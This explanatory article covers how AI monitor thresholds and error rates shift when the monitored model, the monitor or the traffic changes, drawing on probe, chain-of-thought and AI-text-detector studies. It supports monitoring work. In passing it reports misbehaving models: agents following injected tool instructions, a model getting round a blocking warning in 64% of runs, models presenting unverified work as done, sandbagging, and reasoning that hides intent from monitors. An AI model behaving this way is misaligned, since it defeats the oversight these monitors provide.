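# Recalibrating AI Monitor Thresholds When the Monitored Model Changes

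## What does a monitor's threshold do, and why can a new model upset it?

AI monitoring means checking what an AI model (the monitored model) does while it is in use, so that a person or an automatic safeguard can step in before harm occurs. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists plain mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring should reveal. The monitor is a system that examines a transcript, the record of one conversation or task, and gives it a score, with higher scores for more suspicious transcripts. If the score is at or above a cut-off called the threshold, the monitor raises a flag, which may block an answer, halt a task or send the transcript to a human reviewer.

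Operators usually choose that cut-off using transcripts from one model, but models are often replaced. If the new model's transcripts score slightly higher or lower than the old one's, the same cut-off flags a different share of them, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

### What monitors read

A chain-of-thought monitor reads the reasoning text that many current models write before they answer or act, while an output monitor reads only the answers and actions. Either kind of monitor is often another language model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common practice to have a language model review an AI agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both.

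An activation probe is a small classifier that looks for signs of harm in a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes at every layer as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the monitored model produces its activations anyway, so the only added computation is running the probe. Using a second language model to read everything can double the computation. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on its Gemini models.

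Large developers combine these methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal traffic, with activation probes at the bottom and a model-based reviewer above them. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the higher one, and a language model decides the cases in between. If the probe's scores shift in such a system, the number of flags changes, and so does the number of prompts sent to the language model.

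### From scores to error rates

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful transcripts that it flags. The operating point is the pair of rates at the current threshold.

An operator typically fixes the FPR and accepts whatever TPR results. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write this rule as a quantile. For a target rate α, the operator scores a set of harmless prompts (the benign calibration set) and sets the threshold so that a fraction 1 − α of the scores fall below it. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold is at about the tenth-highest score. The calculation uses no harmful examples.

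Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless transcripts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful transcripts follow a normal distribution with mean 2.5 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.326 gives a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, because 1% of harmless transcripts score above it. About 57% of harmful transcripts also score above it.

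A lower threshold would catch more of the harmful transcripts, but it would also raise many more false alarms because the base rate, the share of all transcripts that are harmful, is low. Cisco writes in a blog post about its own attack detectors that attacks are usually below 0.1% of traffic. At exactly 0.1%, a batch of 100,000 transcripts contains 100 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones. The example monitor flags 57 of the harmful transcripts and 999 of the harmless ones, so roughly one flag in nineteen is correct. Lowering the threshold to 1.25, halfway between the two means, would catch 89 harmful transcripts but raise more than 10,500 false alarms.

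Real false-positive budgets are often tighter than 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that guard Anthropic's models against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. Several were calibrated to flag or refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, and the final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. An earlier system was hard to deploy because it refused 0.38% and because of the computing power it needed. (These are shares of all traffic rather than false-positive rates, but the two are nearly equal when almost all traffic is harmless.) A monitor can also apply several thresholds to one score. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes an example policy that blocks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, alerts at 1% and escalates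 at 10%.

### Same ranking, different operating point

Suppose a new model replaces the old one, and all its outputs, harmless and harmful, score 0.5 higher, or all score 0.5 lower. The threshold stays at 2.326.

| Monitored model | FPR | TPR | AUROC | False alarms among 99,900 harmless | Caught among 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0% | 57% | 0.96 | 999 | 57 |
| New model, scores 0.5 higher | 3.4% | 75% | 0.96 | about 3,390 | 75 |
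| New model, scores 0.5 lower | 0.24% | 37% | 0.96 | about 235 | 37 |

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) say that a guardrail with a frozen threshold, one left unchanged after the update, fails closed when the share of harmless prompts it flags at least doubles, and fails open when that share falls by at least half. By these definitions, the example monitor fails closed after the upward shift and fails open after the downward shift. Half a standard deviation is a reasonable assumption, since Shire and Kim measured larger rises in FPR with real probes than the one in this example.

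Failing open is the easier of the two failures to overlook. Reviewers will complain if false alarms rise from 1,000 to 3,400. With the downward shift, however, the queue shrinks from 1,056 flags to about 272, and the share of flags that are correct rises from 5% to 14%. A team that judged its monitor by that share would conclude that the monitor had improved, even though it now missed 63% of harmful transcripts instead of 43%.

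These problems are worse at low false-positive budgets, which put the threshold far out in the tail of the harmless scores, where a small shift changes the area above the threshold by a large factor. If the example monitor had an FPR of 50%, an upward shift of 0.5 would raise it to 69%, a factor of about 1.4. The same shift would multiply an FPR of 1% by 3.4 and an FPR of 0.1% by nearly five.

The AUROC column does not change. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful transcript scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. In the example, the difference between a harmful and a harmless score has mean 2.5 and standard deviation √2, so the probability that it is positive is about 0.96. Adding 0.5 to both scores leaves their difference unchanged. Multiplying every score by 1.3 also leaves the AUROC at 0.96,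 but the FPR at a threshold of 2.326 becomes 3.7%. Any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged.

Researchers like AUROC because it lets them compare detectors without first agreeing on a threshold. But AUROC measures ranking, so a detector with a high value can still be useless as an alarm, even before the monitored model changes. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe on an agent that had just read a tool result containing planted instructions. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold chosen in advance for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to carry out those instructions. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases beforehand and therefore labels the result as insufficiently supported, but a shortfall of two cases is unlikely to explain zero detections.

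Gao's paper also points out that the false alarm rate that matters to people is the rate per task, which rises with the number of steps because each step is another chance for a flag. If each step of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a flag and the steps are independent, a ten-step task has a 40% chance of at least one. For the example monitor, with 1% per step, the chance is just under 10% for ten steps and about 18% for twenty. With that monitor, a new model that takes twenty steps to do a job the old model did in ten would nearly double the chance of a false alarm on the task, even if its scores at each step followed exactly the old distribution.

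### New model, new monitor or new traffic

A jump in the flag rate may reflect any of three different changes, which the research literature does not consistently distinguish.

The monitored model can change while the monitor and the users' requests stay the same. Shire and Kim study this case by keeping the prompts and the probe fixed and swapping the model.

The monitor itself can change. Companies that sell attack detectors retrain them constantly, and Berlin, who works at Cisco, notes that retraining tends to shift the scores, which affects everyone who relies on a cut-off. In Cisco's illustration, a customer who chose a tier that flags 1 request in 1,000 should not find it flagging 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000 without warning. Berlin proposes refitting the relation between scores and false-positive rates on harmless traffic at every release. The same calculation applies when the monitored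 model changes, but the timing is different. A detector company knows when it has retrained its detector, whereas a monitor's operator may not control the monitored model's updates or even hear of them.

The traffic can also change. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% FPR on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. For one detector, which compares a prompt's path through the model's layers with those of reference prompts, the FPR on real users' prompts was between 12% and 27%, depending on which of four models it was monitoring. The rate rose because real users write differently from the people who wrote Dolly, not because any model had been updated.

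The effect of a change in traffic can also depend on the model. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examines a guardrail based on text similarity. The guardrail's calibration rule produced no alerts on 192 legitimate replies from either of two models, but it flagged 8% of one model's legitimate replies and 36% of the other's on new task templates and source formats. The templates and formats changed together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Still, an operator who had checked only the model with the 8% rate would have badly underestimated the problem on the other.

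Several things often change on the same day, which makes the cause harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues compared two generations of classifier while the older one guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer one guarded Claude Opus 4. They argue that the difference between the guarded models mattered little, since earlier work had found the classifier to be the main determinant of robustness. That assumption is reasonable for comparing robustness but would be a poor one for comparing false-positive rates, which a modest shift in scores can triple.

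### What counts as a new monitored model

Switching to another provider counts as a model change, and so does moving to a new version from the same one. A fine-tune, which is further training on a smaller body of data, changes the weights and therefore the text and activations the model produces. Compression also changes all three. One form, quantisation, stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, and operators tend to regard it as an engineering detail. Another, pruning, removes some weights altogether. Shire and Kim cite a study in which one form of pruning lowered the share of prompts that a probe flagged at a fixed threshold.

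Other changes don't alter the model's weights. Many models now have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Turning it up can give a chain-of-thought monitor more text to score, and if the monitor scores passages separately and keeps the highest result, more text also means more chances to cross the threshold. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's messages, can affect a probe because it changes the internal computations that the probe reads. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) replayed finished conversations word for word with an extra system prompt in front. Monitors trained on the replayed versions did almost as well as monitors trained on the originals, so most of the useful information was still there. But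 the researchers trained a new monitor for each condition. If an operator keeps an old probe and threshold, the scores can still shift even when that information is preserved.

### Why old transcripts cannot test a new model

For a probe that reads users' prompts, an operator with access to the new model's weights can rerun the stored benign calibration set and compare each prompt's new score with its old one. Because the prompts are the same, any difference comes from the change in activations.

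The same exercise is useless for a chain-of-thought monitor or an output monitor. These monitors score text that the monitored model wrote, so last year's transcripts will get the same scores as before, apart from any randomness in the monitor, whatever the new model is like. The operator has to run the old prompts through the new model and score its new reasoning and answers. For a probe that reads activations from the model's own answers, replaying stored answers through the new model captures the change in activations but misses the change in wording.

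Harmful transcripts are harder to replace than harmless ones, because the new model has to misbehave to produce them. Their scores also may not change in the same way as those of harmless transcripts. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point to OpenAI's disclosure that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially less monitorable than those of its earlier models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects this trend to continue, based on two proxies that it calls imperfect: how much a model can do without writing down its reasoning, and how far it can control what that reasoning contains.

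A change like this would probably pull the harmful scores toward the harmless ones rather than move both together. If the harmful mean in the worked example fell from 2.5 to 1.5 and the harmless scores stayed where they were, the FPR would stay at 1%, so checking harmless transcripts would reveal no problem, but the TPR would drop from 57% to 20%. The AUROC would also fall this time, to 0.86, but an operator could only see that by scoring harmful transcripts from the new model.

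## How much do chain-of-thought monitors' results differ between models?

Researchers can test how much a chain-of-thought monitor's error rates depend on the model it monitors by keeping the monitor fixed and changing the model. OpenAI now publishes results of this kind with its major releases. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the averages changed little, but results on individual tests changed more, with some rising and others falling.

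### OpenAI's tests and their metric

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. It introduces three types of evaluation, 13 in all, with 24 test environments. Intervention tests change the prompt, such as by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change influenced the answer. Process tests use problems with only a few known routes to the solution and check whether the monitor can identify the route the model took. Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict a verifiable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

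OpenAI runs each monitored model at several levels of reasoning effort. In the system cards (the safety reports that accompany its releases) for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor is always GPT-5 Thinking. It reads the reasoning alone, the actions and final answers alone, or everything.

The headline metric, g-mean², is the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate (TNR). The TNR is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor leaves unflagged, or 1 − FPR. A monitor that catches 80% of harmful transcripts and flags 10% of harmless ones has a g-mean² of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags transcripts by coin flip would be expected to score 0.25.

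OpenAI chose this over F1, a more common metric, because F1 mixes up how readable a model's reasoning is with how often the model misbehaves. F1 combines the TPR with precision, the share of flags that are correct, which falls with the base rate. *CoT monitorability*, a blog post about the choice of metric, works out the dependence. If π is the share of transcripts in which the model misbehaves, then

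F1 = 2π · TPR / (π(1 + TPR) + (1 − π) · FPR).

A monitor can perform equally well on two models but have different F1 scores because one model misbehaves more often. Suppose its TPR is 99% and its FPR is 1% on both. If the first model misbehaves in 90% of transcripts, the monitor's F1 on it is 0.99. If the second misbehaves in 1%, the F1 is 0.66, because half of all flags are false alarms. Comparing F1 scores would make the better-behaved model seem harder to monitor, although g-mean² is 0.98 for both.

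But g-mean² leaves out too much for someone who has to set a threshold. According to the same post, a monitor that catches 64% of misbehaviour with no false alarms gets the same value as one that catches 80% and flags 20% of harmless transcripts. The second would be unusable on most real traffic. In the previous section's worked example, the upward shift in scores would raise g-mean² from 0.56 to 0.72, so a monitor that had just failed closed would look much better.

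The intervention tests calculate the TPR relative to the minimum share of answers that must be due to a hint. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with it. At least three quarters of those answers in the hinted runs must be due to the hint, but nobody can tell which ones. The monitor therefore gets a full score if it flags any three quarters or more of them. This is a sensible way to score a monitor without labels for individual answers, but the resulting rate isn't the share of harmful transcripts that a deployed monitor would catch.

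### Steady averages, unsteady tests

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking was somewhat less monitorable on average than GPT-5 Thinking and slightly more monitorable than GPT-5.2 Thinking. It found GPT-5.5 comparable to the rest of the series and GPT-5.6 Sol similar to GPT-5.5. Monitorability then fell substantially with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI plots the rates in charts and describes the larger changes in the text. The table lists those changes, taken from the system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all for a monitor that reads only the reasoning.

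| New model | Test | Change from earlier models | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Memory: does stored information about the user bias the answer? | FPR rose sharply | The reasoning used the information, but the grader did not judge the final answer biased |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Anti-Scheming | TPR fell, FPR rose | The monitor looked for anything suspicious, the grader for one specific failure |
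| GPT-5.5 | Health Queries, with extra evidence | FPR rose modestly | The monitor mistook an option the model had considered for its final answer |
| GPT-5.5 | Health Queries, with the patient's own diagnosis | TPR fell | The diagnosis swayed the answers, but the reasoning did not cite it as evidence |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Health Queries, with the patient's own diagnosis | TPR rose | The reasoning more often linked the diagnosis to the conclusion |
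| GPT-5.6 Sol | Broken tools and impossible coding tasks | TPR fell | The dishonesty became clear only in the final answer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Destructive Actions | g-mean² rose | The reasoning spelled out planned deletions more explicitly |

The two rows on the patient's own diagnosis show that the TPR fell with one release and rose with the next, on the same test and with the same monitor. An operator who had lowered a threshold because GPT-5.5's chains of thought revealed less would have had reason to raise it again for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average over all tests would not have shown either change.

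Some of the rises in FPR are partly due to disagreements over labels. In the Memory test, the monitor flagged reasoning that mentioned the hint and appeared to use it, but the grader counted these flags as false positives because the hint's effect on the final answer was too subtle for it to detect. OpenAI has withdrawn the Memory and Anti-Scheming tests until it can improve them. In the GPT-5.5 case, however, OpenAI concluded that the monitor really was doing worse, although the affected cases were rare and monitorability on that test stayed at 96%.

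OpenAI tried to lower the monitor's false positive rate by rewriting its prompt to have it infer the model's most likely final answer and judge only that. The rate improved only a little. A yes-or-no monitor's threshold is implicit in its prompt and its own tendencies, so rewording the prompt is an imprecise way to adjust it. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a yes-or-no monitor wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of harmless samples. A rerun on other models produced much higher rates, so the team running it had the monitor return a score between 0 and 1 and set a threshold on that score. Some of the monitors in the rerun were also new, and the threshold needed varied a good deal between monitors, so the monitored models can't account for all of the difference.

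Differences between models' flag rates on realistic work are hard to interpret. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past use and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write the last turn of each conversation, with the earlier turns unchanged. Its monitor rated 73 of Sol's turns (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%) at severity 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4.

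OpenAI interprets Astra's lower flag rate as a sign of better behaviour. But the monitor judges the model's reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, so a lower TPR could account for some of the fall. Separate behavioural tests support OpenAI's interpretation. For example, when blocked by a warning, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. At least part of the improvement is probably real, but the two flag rates aren't enough to determine how much.

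### A monitor that flags nearly everything

OpenAI's results come mostly from its own models. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, monitor six open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and ethics, and added eight kinds of misleading cues, such as a wrong suggestion from the user or an answer the model wasn't supposed to see.

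The study reports two measures. The first is meant to capture cases where the cue changed the model's answer but the monitor missed it. The second is meant to capture cases where the model kept its answer but the monitor flagged it.

| Monitored model | Swayed and missed | Not swayed but flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 1.2% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 2.8% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 3.6% | 55.1% |
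| Qwen3-4B | 3.3% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.5% | 58.7% |

The measure in the last column multiplies the share of all outputs that the monitor flagged by the share of questions on which the model kept its answer. It goes up when a model is harder to mislead, so its near doubling from the smallest model to the largest does not mean that the false-positive rate nearly doubled. The other measure multiplies the share of outputs left unflagged by the share of answers that switched to the cued option. Each product equals the share of cases it is meant to count only if the monitor's flags are independent of whether the answer changed, which would make the monitor useless.

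The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often the monitor flagged outputs. Cues changed between about 20% and 27% of answers, depending on the size of the model. For the missed share to be as low as 1% to 4%, the monitor must have flagged roughly 80% to 95% of all outputs. If it flagged 90% of every model's outputs, the last column would mean that the smallest model kept its answer about a third of the time and the largest about two thirds. Most of the apparent difference in over-flagging could therefore come from how often the models kept their answers, even if the monitor flagged all six at about the same rate.

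Yang and colleagues also conclude that more capable models escape monitoring more often. Their DeepSeek models fit that claim, with the miss rate rising from 1.2% to 3.6%, but in the Qwen family the smallest model has the highest miss rate. The study does establish that this monitor was far too strict to use without changes. They think it gave too much weight to local details, such as whether the reasoning mentioned the cue, and too little to whether the model had overcome the cue through its reasoning.

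They also trained a small Qwen model as a monitor, using pairs of good and bad verdicts. It had the best balance between misses and over-flagging on six of the eight kinds of cue. On the cue that offered unauthorised information, it did worse than the same model before training, and its score on science questions with that cue fell from 81.5 to 52.7 out of 100. That cue swayed models especially often, so a monitor trained to flag less readily probably had more cases to miss.

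Results also vary between monitors on the same kind of reasoning. Of the monitors Yang and colleagues tried, GPT-4o-mini was the most over-sensitive and GPT-5-nano the most under-sensitive. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which tracks g-mean² during the training of two models, treats monitorability as an intrinsic property of the monitored model and uses a second monitor as a check. OpenAI calls it two-sided, meaning that it depends on the monitor as well. The evidence favours OpenAI, which got better results on the same GPT-5 Thinking model from monitors that were larger or reasoned for longer. A threshold is therefore specific to one pair of monitor and monitored model.

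### What makes the scores move

Length of reasoning is the best-supported explanation for why monitoring results differ between models. OpenAI found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. It also tested the effect of giving the monitor more text from the same model. After the model had answered, OpenAI asked it follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, and gave the monitor the new reasoning too. Monitorability improved, especially at low reasoning effort, but it improved less when the monitor saw only the model's answer to the follow-up.

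Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of shortening or extending the reasoning of Qwen3-4B. With methods that produced longer responses, the model was more likely to mention the cue (a correlation of 0.63), and the monitor missed fewer of the answers that the cue had swayed. Eight methods on one small model are weak evidence, but the result agrees with OpenAI's.

In the system cards, GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote much shorter reasoning than GPT-5 Thinking on exactly the two tests where it did worst. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 on Scruples, which tests whether a model changes its moral judgements to suit the user. Most of that gap disappeared when OpenAI compared traces of similar length.

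*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports an exception. DiffusionGemma is a variant of Google's Gemma that generates text in whole blocks instead of word by word. It reasoned less than Gemma on every monitorability test, yet its monitorability was similar. The paper notes that its reasoning spanned many blocks written one after another, which may have kept that reasoning similar to an ordinary model's.

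Replacing the monitored model can change the monitor's operating point even if the new model reasons in the same style as the old one. OpenAI found that a small model at high reasoning effort could roughly match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor. Switching from the small model to the large one would probably lower the TPR, and a test at a single effort setting could miss the drop. Longer reasoning can also raise the FPR.

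The effect of style is harder to isolate. A model that reasons by listing options and rejecting them will mention many things it does not go on to do. GPT-5.5's false alarms on the health questions arose this way, and Yang and colleagues describe the same weakness in their monitor. But these comparisons change the content of the reasoning along with its style. To measure the effect of style or formatting alone, someone would have to rewrite the same reasoning, for example as a bulleted list or in a more hesitant tone, and compare the monitor's scores for the two versions.

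The TPR depends most on how often a model states its intentions. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the Destructive Actions test because it described its planned deletions more explicitly, and OpenAI warns that this does not mean it deleted more. On the tests with broken tools, GPT-5.5 often stated in its reasoning that it would answer as though its changes had gone through. Sol tended to treat the failure as temporary, or planned to be open about it, and then presented unverified work as finished, so a monitor that read only its reasoning had little to detect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as even less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

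A lower threshold helps only if the reasoning still contains some weaker sign that the user influenced the answer. On Scruples, Sol often reasoned about the moral question without mentioning that the user had suggested an answer. Such transcripts look much like ones in which the suggestion had no influence, so a threshold low enough to flag the first kind would also flag the second.

Many providers show only a summary of the raw reasoning, so OpenAI could compare its results with those of only three models from other companies that expose their full chain of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. Outside evaluators face the same limit with OpenAI's models. Apollo Research had no access to Sol's reasoning, so when it tested Astra for signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, it compared the results with GPT-5.5's instead.

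Rates measured on raw reasoning may not hold for summaries. A summary is shorter and more uniform in style, and it may omit the one sentence that revealed the model's intention. The monitor's scores may also shift when the provider updates the summariser, even if the monitored model hasn't changed.

The last possible cause is leniency, a tendency for a monitor to judge text from its own model family less strictly. OpenAI's evaluations can't show whether this happens, because the monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, is closely related to most of the models it reads. If it were lenient towards them, it would flag fewer of their transcripts, both harmful and harmless. But familiarity could also raise the TPR, because a monitor may be better at understanding phrases that it uses itself.

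Separating these effects requires monitors from at least two model families, each reading transcripts from both. Suppose a monitor from family A flags 2% of family A's harmless transcripts and 5% of family B's. If a monitor from family B gives the same rates, the difference comes from the transcripts, because family B's harmless reasoning looks more suspicious to both monitors. If it instead flags 5% of family A's and 2% of family B's, each monitor flags its own family less often. Repeating the comparison on harmful transcripts would show whether monitors also miss more of the harmful transcripts from their own family. An operator who switches provider but keeps the old monitor changes both the style of the transcripts and whether the monitor and model share a family, and sees only the combined effect.

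### Each model gets a different test

Another problem with all of these comparisons is that the same evaluation produces different test cases for different models, because a monitor can only catch misbehaviour that occurs, and models misbehave on different prompts. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one outcome-property dataset its researchers ran, so they had no TPR to report.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI now decides which questions count in intervention tests. The model answers each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without. OpenAI uses 18 runs of each kind to check whether the intervention had a clear effect, meaning one more than 1.96 times its standard error, and the other 12 to compute the metric. Splitting the runs prevents the same chance variation from both getting a question selected and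 inflating its result.

A single run can decide whether two models are compared on a question. If a model gives the target answer in 4 of 18 runs without a hint and 9 of 18 with it, the effect is 1.8 standard errors and the question is excluded. If the model gives that answer in 10 of 18 runs with the hint, the effect is 2.2 standard errors and the question may be included.

Before OpenAI adopted this rule, its results on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) seemed to show monitorability falling late in one model's training. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, and that the metric was detecting ordinary wrong answers. Under the rule, too few questions qualify after about training step 600 for OpenAI to report a value.

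As a model's behaviour improves, the remaining harmful cases become fewer and more unusual. GPT-5.6 Sol seldom falsely promised to keep working in the background, so each of its results on that test rests on two to five cases. In those cases, the model often planned in its reasoning to avoid such a promise, then made a subtle one in its final answer. Even if the cases were typical, a monitor that caught three out of five could have a true TPR anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Grading errors can also depend on the model. A more capable model may find an honest solution to a task that was meant to be impossible, and an automatic grader would record that as cheating.

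Comparisons of chain-of-thought monitors usually report rates, products of rates or AUROC for each model, but seldom the full distribution of scores. Readers need that distribution to work out where a new threshold should go. A monitor might have a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% on each of two models at the same threshold, yet need quite different thresholds to reach an FPR of 0.1%, because those thresholds depend on the highest-scoring 0.1% of each model's harmless transcripts.

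## What happens to output detectors when a new model generation arrives?

The fullest record of how a text classifier performs as new models are released comes from scientific publishing, where journals and conferences now screen manuscripts for AI-written text. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran a commercial detector on every submission to one of its tracks and rejected 178 (18.4%) without review.

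Such a detector works much like an output monitor, with human writing in place of harmless transcripts and AI writing in place of harmful ones. Its FPR is the share of human texts it flags, and its TPR is the share of AI texts it flags.

### Twenty-three models at one false-positive rate

For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) collected abstracts that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published between 2009 and 2018, well before ChatGPT. They had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 of these abstracts. Fourteen versions came from OpenAI, four from Meta and five from Alibaba, released from June 2023 to August 2026. Each model condensed an abstract into bullet points and then expanded them into a new abstract.

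They made each detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, a small language model with 125 million parameters, on 3,164 human abstracts and one rewrite of each. They tested it on 791 other papers and repeated every experiment with ten random splits. To get a false positive rate of 1%, they set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of 5,000 other human abstracts. The detectors differed only in which models had written the training rewrites.

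The study compares four ways of maintaining a detector.

| Scenario | Training rewrites come from | Rewrites caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | The version under test | Median 99.9% |
| Past and current versions | That version and the vendor's earlier ones | Median 99.3% |
| Past versions only | The vendor's earlier versions | At least 85% for 18 of 20 versions, but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
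| Frozen | The vendor's earliest version in the study | At most 0.6% from GPT-5 onward (frozen at GPT-4); 86% for Qwen3.8 (frozen at Qwen2.5) |

The past-only scenario matters most in practice, because text from a new model usually reaches a detector before anyone has trained the detector on it. This scenario covers 20 versions and excludes each vendor's earliest version, which has no predecessor. Eighteen of the 20 caused no collapse, and their median TPR was 95.4%. The two exceptions were GPT-5, the first of its generation, and Muse-Glimmer, the first open-weight model in Meta's Muse family. Meta's earlier versions in the study were all Llama models.

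These two failures would have been hard to predict from the release notes. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 4 both had new architectures, yet past-only detectors caught 94.7% of Qwen3's rewrites and 99.2% of Llama 4's. A model's age doesn't reliably predict detector performance either. *LLMTrace* (2025) found that one of its detectors had higher F1 scores on newer models, probably because its training data contained more text like theirs.

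The detector frozen at GPT-4 did worse than chance, flagging 1% of human abstracts but at most 0.6% of those rewritten by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI model.

A looser threshold would have helped much more with the collapse on GPT-5 than with the one on Muse-Glimmer. When Nakajima and Mizuno allowed a false positive rate of 5%, the past-only detectors caught 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites but 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's. Most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites scored below the top 5% of human abstracts, so catching them would have required flagging many human authors.

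A simpler detector that used only word frequencies showed both collapses too. Trained on past versions, it caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. The researchers also tried two other rewriting prompts on 500 abstracts. For the same two models, detection rates after training only on past versions were between 5.8% and 15.3%.

### Why generation matters more than vendor

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained one detector per version and tested each on all 23 versions. The detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model of about the same age. The detector trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company.

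Detectors trained on newer models can also miss the output of older ones. Detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. In 47 of 104 pairs of versions from the same vendor with different release dates, the detector trained on the earlier version caught fewer than half of the later version's rewrites. In 41 of the pairs, the detector trained on the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier version's rewrites. An operator who retrains only on the newest model may therefore stop catching the output of older models that are still in use.

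The researchers' candidate explanation is vocabulary. For each version, they counted how often every word appeared in its rewrites, then measured the distance between versions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If P(w) and Q(w) are the shares of word w in the two versions' rewrites, and M(w) is the average of the two shares, then

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w)/M(w)),

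with both sums running over all words. The JSD is 0 if the two versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. For example, suppose there are only two words, "show" and "reveal". If one model uses "show" 80% of the time and the other uses it 20% of the time, the JSD is 0.28. If the shares are 60% and 40%, it is only 0.03.

Across all 253 pairs of versions, Nakajima and Mizuno found a rank correlation of −0.85 between the JSD and the TPR averaged over both directions. A correlation of −1 would mean that detection always got worse as the difference in vocabulary increased. The correlation was −0.92 within vendors and −0.74 across them, and it was still −0.80 after adjusting for vendor, release dates and length. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their nearest predecessor.

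A detector can work on a competitor's model and fail on the same company's next one because models released around the same time often use similar words. This is perhaps because their developers use similar training data and methods, although the study doesn't test that. Sharing a vendor can still help. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, also rewrote scientific abstracts with several models and found that detectors transferred better within Google's Gemini family.

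The correlation does not prove that vocabulary causes the failures, since other writing habits change along with word choice. Two people compared 80 rewrites with the originals and recorded several such habits. GPT-5 used more hyphens than the human author in 30 of 40 abstracts, while Llama 4 Maverick did so in five. Llama 4 Maverick used "we" less often than the author in 28 of 40, while GPT-5 did so in seven.

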